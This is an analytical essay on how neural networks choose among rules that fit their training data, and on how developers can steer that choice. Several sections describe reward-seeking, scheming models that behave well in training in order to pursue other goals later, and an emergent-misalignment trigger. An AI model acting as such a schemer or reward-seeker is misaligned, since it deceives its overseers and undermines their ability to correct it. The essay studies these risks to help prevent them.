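Højmark and colleagues had expected an increase, though not its size. They reasoned that tracking the grader earns a high score under almost any system of rewards. This is an argument about how widely a strategy works, and simplicity alone could point the other way, since a model that just does each task needs no idea of a grader at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motivations that would score equally well in training. (The next section considers what this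 implies about the goals of more advanced systems.)

The argument from wide usefulness also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* implies that this holds even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start. To see why, suppose a full course of training multiplies the odds of a strategy that works in every environment by e^10, or about 22,000. A habit that works in only one environment gains only during the share of training spent there. With two environments that share is half, so the habit's odds grow by a factor of e^5, and the general strategy gains on it by a factor of 148. With 20 environments and the same total amount of training, the general strategy gains on the habit by a factor of about 13,000. If the general strategy started out 10,000 times rarer than the habit, it would overtake the habit with 20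 environments but not with two.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on different training pipelines and models, and they hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been only qualitative. Developers could test the prediction about varied training more directly by training some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, then using a method like the one used on o3 to measure each copy's reward-seeking.

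A related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and the polite ones happen to be correct more often. If training multiplies the probability of polite answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 60%. The grader never has to reward politeness itself. In a small simulation, the researchers confirmed that a trait spreads when it goes along with quality and declines when it goes against it. A trait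 that no answer shows cannot spread at all.

If two rules earn the same reward on every training task, following one rather than the other has no covariance with reward. Selection then leaves their proportions unchanged, just as Bayes' rule does when the likelihood ratio is one. So if selection made o3 more of a reward-seeker, reward-seeking must have earned more than the alternatives somewhere in training, perhaps on tasks where a narrower habit failed or where the grader rewarded something its designers had not intended. The other possibility is that reward-seeking increased as a side effect of changes in other behaviours, because the network's weights connect them. The simple form of the equation leaves out such side effects.

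## What follows for arguments about the goals an AI will have?

An AI system that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to could behave identically throughout training. The training data would then be ambiguous in the same way as photographs of cows on grass. Scheming means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) reserves the word for models that understand the process that trains them and earn reward in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He estimates a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation and coherently pursues goals. He bases much of that estimate on an argument about how many goals would lead a model to scheme.

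### Counting goals

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one run of a task. The counting argument then has four steps:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It might want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, it will collect coins now if that helps it gain power later.
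3. So more scheming goals than other goals lead to high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming would work. Carlsmith points out that training might keep changing a schemer's goal. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples collect coins equally well, so the reward doesn't stop one goal from drifting into the other. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, so the count would include fewer long-term goals.

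The fourth step, in its strict form, treats every goal that earns high reward as equally likely. Carlsmith doubts this inference. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate. Training might likewise be more likely to produce one type of model. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think that training won't produce schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits this is not a principled argument.

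Training could also overcome a very lopsided count. Carlsmith notes that if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 steps of gradient descent that each halved the scheming goals' share would cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But a step can reduce that share only if schemers earn less reward on it than other models do.

### Splitting a goal

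The count also depends on what we treat as one goal. Suppose five goals fit the training data. Two of them, gold coins and reward, don't involve scheming, while the other three, paperclips, staples and happiness, do. We could divide the paperclip goal into ten, one for each colour of paperclip. If all the coins in training were the same size, we could also divide the coin goal into 100 versions that differ in how much they value larger coins. All these versions earn the same reward in training.

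| How we list the goals | Scheming | Other | Chance of scheming if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type only | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Five goals | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Paperclips split by colour | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Coins split by size as well | 12 | 101 | 11% |

The training is the same in every row. Splitting a goal by colour would do no harm if we knew how often training produced each goal. If one run in 100 produced a model with the goal of making paperclips, the goals for the ten colours would add up to that 1%. But we would have learned the 1% from training runs, not from a list of goals. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite, and that it needs a measure (a rule for how much weight each region gets) instead of a literal count.

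The looser argument has a milder form of the same problem. Carlsmith would not give significant weight to the possibility that a model schemes because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that is only one odd goal among many. But we could divide that goal into as many goals as we like, by employee and by size of raise. To dismiss the possibility, we need some sense of which divisions are natural, which the looser argument doesn't provide.

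### Would the same count predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, and that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that ordinary networks will overfit, meaning that they will fit their training examples but fail on new ones. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalize, so treating each way as equally likely would lead us to expect overfitting.

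Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

19,999^99,999,008

which has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. The trained network nevertheless learned to solve new problems. Belrose and Pope add that networks can represent the bad functions too. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to fail on new cases, their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize.

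Huemer's proviso puts equal weights on whatever explains the rest. It might therefore allow indifference between goals without indifference between functions, if a network had a separate component that held its goal and directed everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will work this way, and regard a goal as a summary of how a system behaves. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would probably find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. The planner has an explicit internal objective, but that objective is a poor guide to what it does.

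Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example refutes the strict argument, since it shows that counting functions can give badly wrong predictions about training. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming improbable. Belrose and Pope also need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they offer only briefly. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on subtle signs that it could escape. How sharp that change is also depends on how we describe the inputs. It may be sharp relative to the words a model reads but gradual relative to an internal feature such as "nobody is checking this".

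Carlsmith's looser argument was meant for people who do not know what training favours, and that ignorance is no reason for a figure as low as 0.1%. Before anyone had tested large networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. We now know that they usually avoid it, which is evidence about which functions training favours but may not reveal much about goals, just as knowing that Bob walked past ten shoe shops to reach a bookshop doesn't tell us where he will have dinner. This is a fair defence of keeping an open mind, but it doesn't support a particular number, since "substantial weight" could mean 5% as easily as 25%.

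### Counting programs instead

In the comments below Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that a proper count, which includes every program that implements a function, does not predict overfitting. As with the random programs that had an "end" marker, shorter code leaves more bits free to vary. If a table of memorized answers uses 600 bits of a 1,000-bit program and a rule for addition uses 100, there are 2^400 programs with the table and 2^900 with the rule.

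One commenter therefore described counting and simplicity as "two sides of the same coin". The same calculation can be applied to scheming. Suppose that it takes 50 bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer can have anything in those 50 bits, but it needs s bits of extra machinery to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and to recognise when to stop behaving well. Then

schemers / non-schemers = 2^(50 − s)

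Schemers are about a billion times as common if s is 20, and about a billionth as common if s is 80. A different programming language could easily change either length by 30 bits, so we can't determine whether schemers are more common by counting programs until we choose a language.

The count also depends on which models we include. The same commenter argued that a powerful AI would be able to plan and deceive anyway, so we should not count that ability as an extra requirement of scheming. That would make s small. It would also mean that the argument does not apply to systems without the ability, such as the agents that ran past the coin.

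For a neural network, the obvious measure is the prior over functions that random weights induce, corrected for whatever training adds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* divides the problem similarly. It predicts a model's motivations from implicit priors over patterns of thought and from how far the behaviour those motivations produce causes training to select them. The post describes schemers as in some sense "vastly more" numerous than fitness-seekers, which aim at whatever training selects for, such as reward. One reader of the post objected that counting arguments are invalid unless grounded in the network's prior.

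That is the right objection, but it does not favour either side until someone measures the prior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* takes a step towards this by estimating how likely random starting weights are to land in the region around a trained model where behaviour stays almost the same. It applies the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model. To compare schemers with other models, researchers would need a way to tell which type each region belongs to, and would then have to add up the probabilities of all the regions of each type. They would also have to allow for gradient descent, which does not reach regions exactly in proportion to their size.

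### Are scheming goals simpler?

Another argument for expecting scheming starts from the claim that training favours simple models. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas a model that does not scheme may need a complicated one, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly.

Carlsmith thinks schemers' simplicity advantage is real but probably tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would still need those parameters, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It could save only the parameters used to point to one concept rather than another as its goal. Fifty bits are enough to specify any one of 2^50 concepts, and at one parameter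 per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

But a schemer has to do extra reasoning. Carlsmith estimates that if a model can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and needs ten of them to decide to cooperate with training, scheming uses 0.1% of its computation. He guesses that this extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, though he calls the comparison a toy calculation. It compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and nobody knows how much computation is equivalent to a given saving in parameters.

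Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters that can be used to earn more reward, 50 parameters in a trillion are negligible. But if training favours simple models as a simplicity prior does, each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, and 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million billion. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles for simplicity, but his estimates of size apply to the first. The case for dismissing the simplicity argument is therefore weaker if networks have a strong simplicity prior.

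A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. Carlsmith points out that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a model with that goal even if every task had been about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. The problem could be avoided by assuming that whatever matters during training becomes simple for the model to pursue, but then the intended goal would be simple too.

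### Are aligned goals simpler?

Whether simplicity favours the goals developers want also depends on the language used to describe them. A model that has learned the concept "what the developers intend" could perhaps specify that goal briefly by referring to the concept. A language of physical quantities could describe hydrogen briefly but would need a very long description of the developers' intentions. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a bias towards simplicity can work against alignment, because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions. A model might learn a simpler substitute even if only the intended behaviour would fit the training data perfectly.

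One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that every reasonable measure gives most of its weight to goals that differ from human values. If that were true, we would not need to know which measure was right. But someone has to decide which measures are reasonable, and a measure that matched what training does might be an exception. Another commenter objected that similar reasoning would seem to rule out much of what deep learning already does well. Almost all possible values for a coin's chance of heads are wrong, yet after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can be confident the chance is close to 0.6.

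Counting possible goals or claiming that aligned goals are simpler therefore cannot establish which goals an AI will have without evidence about training, and that evidence is thin so far. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the chance that training on ambiguous rewards leads to undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and on how people use it. By then, researchers had seen models learn unintended goals, but had not yet seen training on ambiguous rewards produce long-term ones.

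Behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence of whether a model is scheming, since a schemer would try to pass them. The experiments that changed o3's beliefs suggest a better approach, though a model may wish to please the grader without planning beyond the current task. To look for scheming, researchers could instead give copies of a model different beliefs about whether good behaviour in training would protect its goals from change. A schemer that behaves well to protect its goals should behave worse if it believes they will change anyway.

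## How can developers steer the choice?

When several rules fit the training data, a developer who wants the model to learn a particular one can change the data, the network's design, the starting weights, or how the trained model is fine-tuned. Each of these can change which rule the model is likely to learn, but the developer has to supply information about the intended rule that the original data did not contain.

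### Adding examples that separate the rules

The most direct remedy is to collect examples for which the rules give different answers. A photograph of a cow on tarmac is strong evidence against the grass rule, but one among thousands may have little effect before training stops.

A theorem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives another reason to add many such examples. Suppose a network's average loss on a whole sequence is only 0.01 bits above the lowest possible, and a certain opening occurs in one sequence in a million. After that opening, the network could make its next 10,000 predictions no better than coin flips. Each would add at most one bit to the loss in one sequence in a million, so the average would rise by at most 0.01 bits. If the developer adds sequences with that opening until it occurs in one in a thousand, the same average loss allows only ten such predictions. These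 figures describe the worst case, and a real network may do much better, but they show how a network with a low average loss can still fail badly in rare situations.

To add the right examples, the developer has to know where the rules disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a method for developers who suspect that their labels are ambiguous but don't know how. In the first stage, several classifiers learn to label the training examples correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the setting where the developer plans to use the classifier. For the cow classifier, these could be pictures from a car's camera. In the second stage, the developer labels a few of the disputed examples and keeps the classifier that gets them right. If each label rules out half of the remaining classifiers, three labels are enough to choose among eight.

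The method, like a reference prior built from unlabelled images, fails if the images contain no cows on roads. Disagreement is also too easy to produce, because for any new photograph, some rules that fit all the training examples give one answer and some give the other. The developer therefore depends on the network's own bias to propose rules worth asking about.

Some newer work keeps several solutions without trying to determine which is right. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that continue to adapt after training, using unlabelled photographs. They took an existing method, which adjusts some of a classifier's weights to make its predictions more confident, and ran it five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The five resulting classifiers were almost equally confident,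 but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most confident one reached only 34.6%.

Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt several copies of a model at once, train them to differ, and average their predictions. This improved on earlier methods by 1–4% across several kinds of test. Averaging reduces the effect of an unlucky training run, but it doesn't show which rule the developer meant. If half the copies follow the animal rule and half follow the grass rule, their average for a cow on tarmac favors neither answer. A vehicle could at least be programmed to slow down when that happens.

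### Redesigning the network

A developer can also change which rules a network learns easily by changing the size of its initial weights or its activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a computer search to design activation functions for particular datasets. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve the trained network's results on examples it had not been trained on. Each round started from new random weights so that the function would not suit just one starting point.

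On four collections of images, the search hardly improved on the standard ReLU function. When it started from ReLU, it produced a slightly smoothed version much like one developers already use. But when the networks had to predict a digit's value as a number, instead of choosing one of ten categories, irregular functions did much better than ReLU. On 16 sets of tabular data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition that wraps around, a single function learned for all of them scored 61.5% on average, against 19.9% for ReLU.

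On the tasks where ReLU did badly, the networks that did better had learned more complex functions. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two examples. But on one set of house-number photographs, networks with different activation functions had the same complexity and different accuracy.

Their test with ambiguous data used collages that joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. In training, both halves matched the label. In testing, one half matched it and the other was random. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits, so they did no better than guessing when only the photograph matched the label. Networks with an activation function designed for the photographs relied more on them.

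The steered networks were less accurate on the photographs than a ReLU network trained on unambiguous collages, and after long enough training they again relied mainly on the digits. The search for an activation function also needed validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. The developer therefore still had to supply examples that separated the rules, although those examples shaped the activation function instead of training the network's weights directly. This could be worthwhile if the function can be reused, and the results on the algorithmic tasks suggest that some functions work well across related problems.

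### Teaching a network a chosen prior

Developers can also write down a prior and train a network to behave as if it had that prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their prior gives more weight to languages with short definitions built from a chosen set of basic operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one.

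To transfer this prior to the network, a computer draws a language from the prior, trains a copy of the network on some of the language's strings, and tests the copy on others. It then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better. After many thousands of rounds, the starting weights let the network learn such languages quickly.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the prepared network on 56 languages not used in its preparation. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task. The prepared network came close to the Bayesian program. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the program took between one minute and seven days.

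*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method supplies a good starting point, not a prior. The method changes only the starting weights, whereas a prior would keep counting against bad hypotheses throughout training. The original experiments stopped after 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued training for about 55 passes, the networks fitted the training strings better but predicted new strings worse.

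The original test had also compared only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which appeared in training. Well and colleagues therefore used the language in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 training strings, the network scored perfectly on the original test. But it could tell when a string should end only if the string had at most 38 A's, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number. More data did not solve the problem, since the network's limit was 51 A's after ten training strings and 45 after 100,000.

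*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) suggests that meta-learning teaches a network useful components, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages. If so, developers should choose practice tasks that require the mechanisms they want the network to learn, since a language with a short definition may not teach it to count.

A starting point can have the same effect as a prior. In the linear cow classifier with equal scales for its animal and grass scores, the two scores are equal in every training photograph, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. The prediction for a cow on tarmac is the difference between the weights, so it never changes. If training starts with weights of 0.8 for the animal and 0 for grass, it ends with 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction stays at 0.8 however long training lasts. With the formal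 languages, however, a network could lower its training loss further by memorizing the training strings than by learning the language, so longer training moved the weights away from their good starting point.

### Adding description length to the objective

A developer could meet the objection of Well and colleagues by building a simplicity prior into the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed such an objective for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. The objective is the number of bits needed to describe the network's weights plus the number needed to record the labels, as in a two-part code. They proved that, as the networks grow, the lowest achievable total approaches that of the best computer program, up to a constant that depends on the reference machine.

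The researchers tested the objective by training networks to classify strings by whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. All the networks fitted the training strings perfectly. On longer strings, networks trained the ordinary way reached 56.4% accuracy and those trained with the new objective reached 60.4%, while guessing would get about half right. The researchers also set a network's weights by hand to carry out the correct method, and it classified every long string correctly. Describing these weights took about 870 bits, compared with 2.8 million for the weights found by training.

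The objective favoured the right solution by a huge margin, but gradient descent did not reach it from a random start. A developer who writes a suitable prior into the objective still needs a way to optimize that objective.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

A developer can also teach a preference through a very large number of examples. If a network learns to predict sequences from many sources, the predictions with the lowest average loss are those of a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the mix of sources, so the developer can change the prior by changing the mix. For instance, if three-quarters of the training sequences that begin with ten zeros continue with another zero, the best prediction after ten zeros is a 3/4 chance of another zero.

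In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. Larger networks predicted better. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings.

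The researchers point out that a universal machine may give little probability to the tasks people care about, whereas text written by people reflects those tasks. They therefore suggest making useful programs more common in the mix. This amounts to choosing a different reference machine, as does using a biased coin in Solomonoff's method.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) automated this choice. One network writes programs and another learns to predict their outputs. The first earns a reward for programs that push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. With the same computation, this worked much better than drawing programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, the only recognizable number sequences were arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The program-writing network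 had found the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

The resulting predictors got better at predicting text, images, music and speech without training on any of them. A third kind of training data, generated from random grammars, worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound. These experiments used networks with fewer than 25 million weights, so the results may not hold for large models. Human choices also shaped the supposedly general source of data. Cowsik and colleagues picked the reward after trying several, and tuned the training settings using real text and DNA sequences.

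### Pretraining as a prior

A fine-tuned language model gets much of its inductive bias from pretraining. When the model fine-tuned on old names for birds began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, it was presumably drawing on what it had learned about that century in pretraining.

Developers can adjust this bias with little data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of simple algorithms before the usual pretraining. In a diagnostic test, a small transformer read 30 labelled items and had to recall one. Training it first on sequences of correctly nested brackets raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled these sequences, so it came from their structure and not their symbols.

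In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, adding 0.1–0.3% of such data at the start improved the results of ordinary pretraining. The models could also reach the same loss with only 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) likewise reports that models pretrained on the output of random computations later learned faster from real data and generalized better.

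Different kinds of pretraining data improved different skills, but some of what the models learned interfered with later tasks. For example, after pretraining models to copy sequences, Jiang and colleagues kept only the weights of the attention layers and reset the rest. Accuracy on the recall task was 80 percentage points higher than when they kept all the weights. A developer who adds a new kind of pretraining data may therefore introduce preferences that turn out to hurt performance on a later task.

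Jiang and colleagues measured how well and how quickly models learned, but did not test which of two equally good rules a model would choose. In earlier experiments with mazes and pictures of digits, however, networks tended to rely on whichever feature they learned faster. Pretraining that helps a model learn one skill faster should therefore favour rules that use that skill. Researchers could test this by pretraining two copies of a model on different data, fine-tuning both on the same ambiguous examples, and comparing their answers where the rules disagree.

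### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and one way to prevent this is to change the instructions that accompany the examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out when people use the model.

The odds form of Bayes' rule suggests why this counterintuitive approach works. Suppose a reply with a security flaw has a probability of 1% if the model is normally well-meaning and 50% if it is normally malicious. Each flawed reply then favours the malicious description by 50 to 1. If the instructions tell the model to be malicious, a flawed reply might have a probability of 50% either way. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the example provides no evidence about how the model should behave without that instruction.

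Models trained in this way rarely showed the malicious behaviour when they had no special instructions, or when the instructions told them to be helpful and honest. But they had still learned it, and the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back. So, to some degree, did instructions that mentioned writing code, even "You write secure code". The method had made the bad behaviour depend on a broader cue than the line used in training. The method also requires the developer to name the unwanted trait in advance, and someone who fine-tunes a model on old bird names would be unlikely to think of adding "You live in the nineteenth century".

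Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the model's internal calculations instead. The developer looks for a direction in the model's internal values that represents an unwanted concept, and removes the component along that direction during fine-tuning. In the linear cow classifier, the developer would set the grass score to zero during training. If both weights start at zero, the grass weight never changes and the animal weight rises to 1, so the classifier recognises a cow on tarmac even though no training example showed one.

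The example is easy because the grass score is a single, labelled number. In a large network, the developer first has to find which component represents grass. Training can still use any information about grass that remains elsewhere in the network, and removing a component that also carries information about animals will make the intended rule harder to learn.

### Stating or testing the intended rule

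A developer can specify the intended rule in advance or recognise it by testing candidates. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar difference between two schools of statistics. A Bayesian puts a bias into the prior before seeing any data, while a scientist who cannot write down a prior can supply the bias gradually, by proposing hypotheses to test one after another. Testing candidates suits the cow classifier, because most people can recognise a cow in a photograph even if they could not define one for a computer.

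However, tests only show how a model behaves in the cases they cover. A classifier that correctly labels 100 photographs of cows on tarmac may recognise a cow in snow, but only if its bias leads it to generalise from tarmac to snow. And if a model behaves badly only when it can detect that nobody is checking, the developer may be unable to create a test that exposes this.

A developer who does nothing to steer the choice still relies on a bias inherited from earlier design decisions. According to Teney and colleagues, researchers settled on activation functions like ReLU by trial and error, largely by improving results on images. Someone who trains a standard network on a table of loan applications is therefore using a bias that researchers selected largely because it worked well on images.
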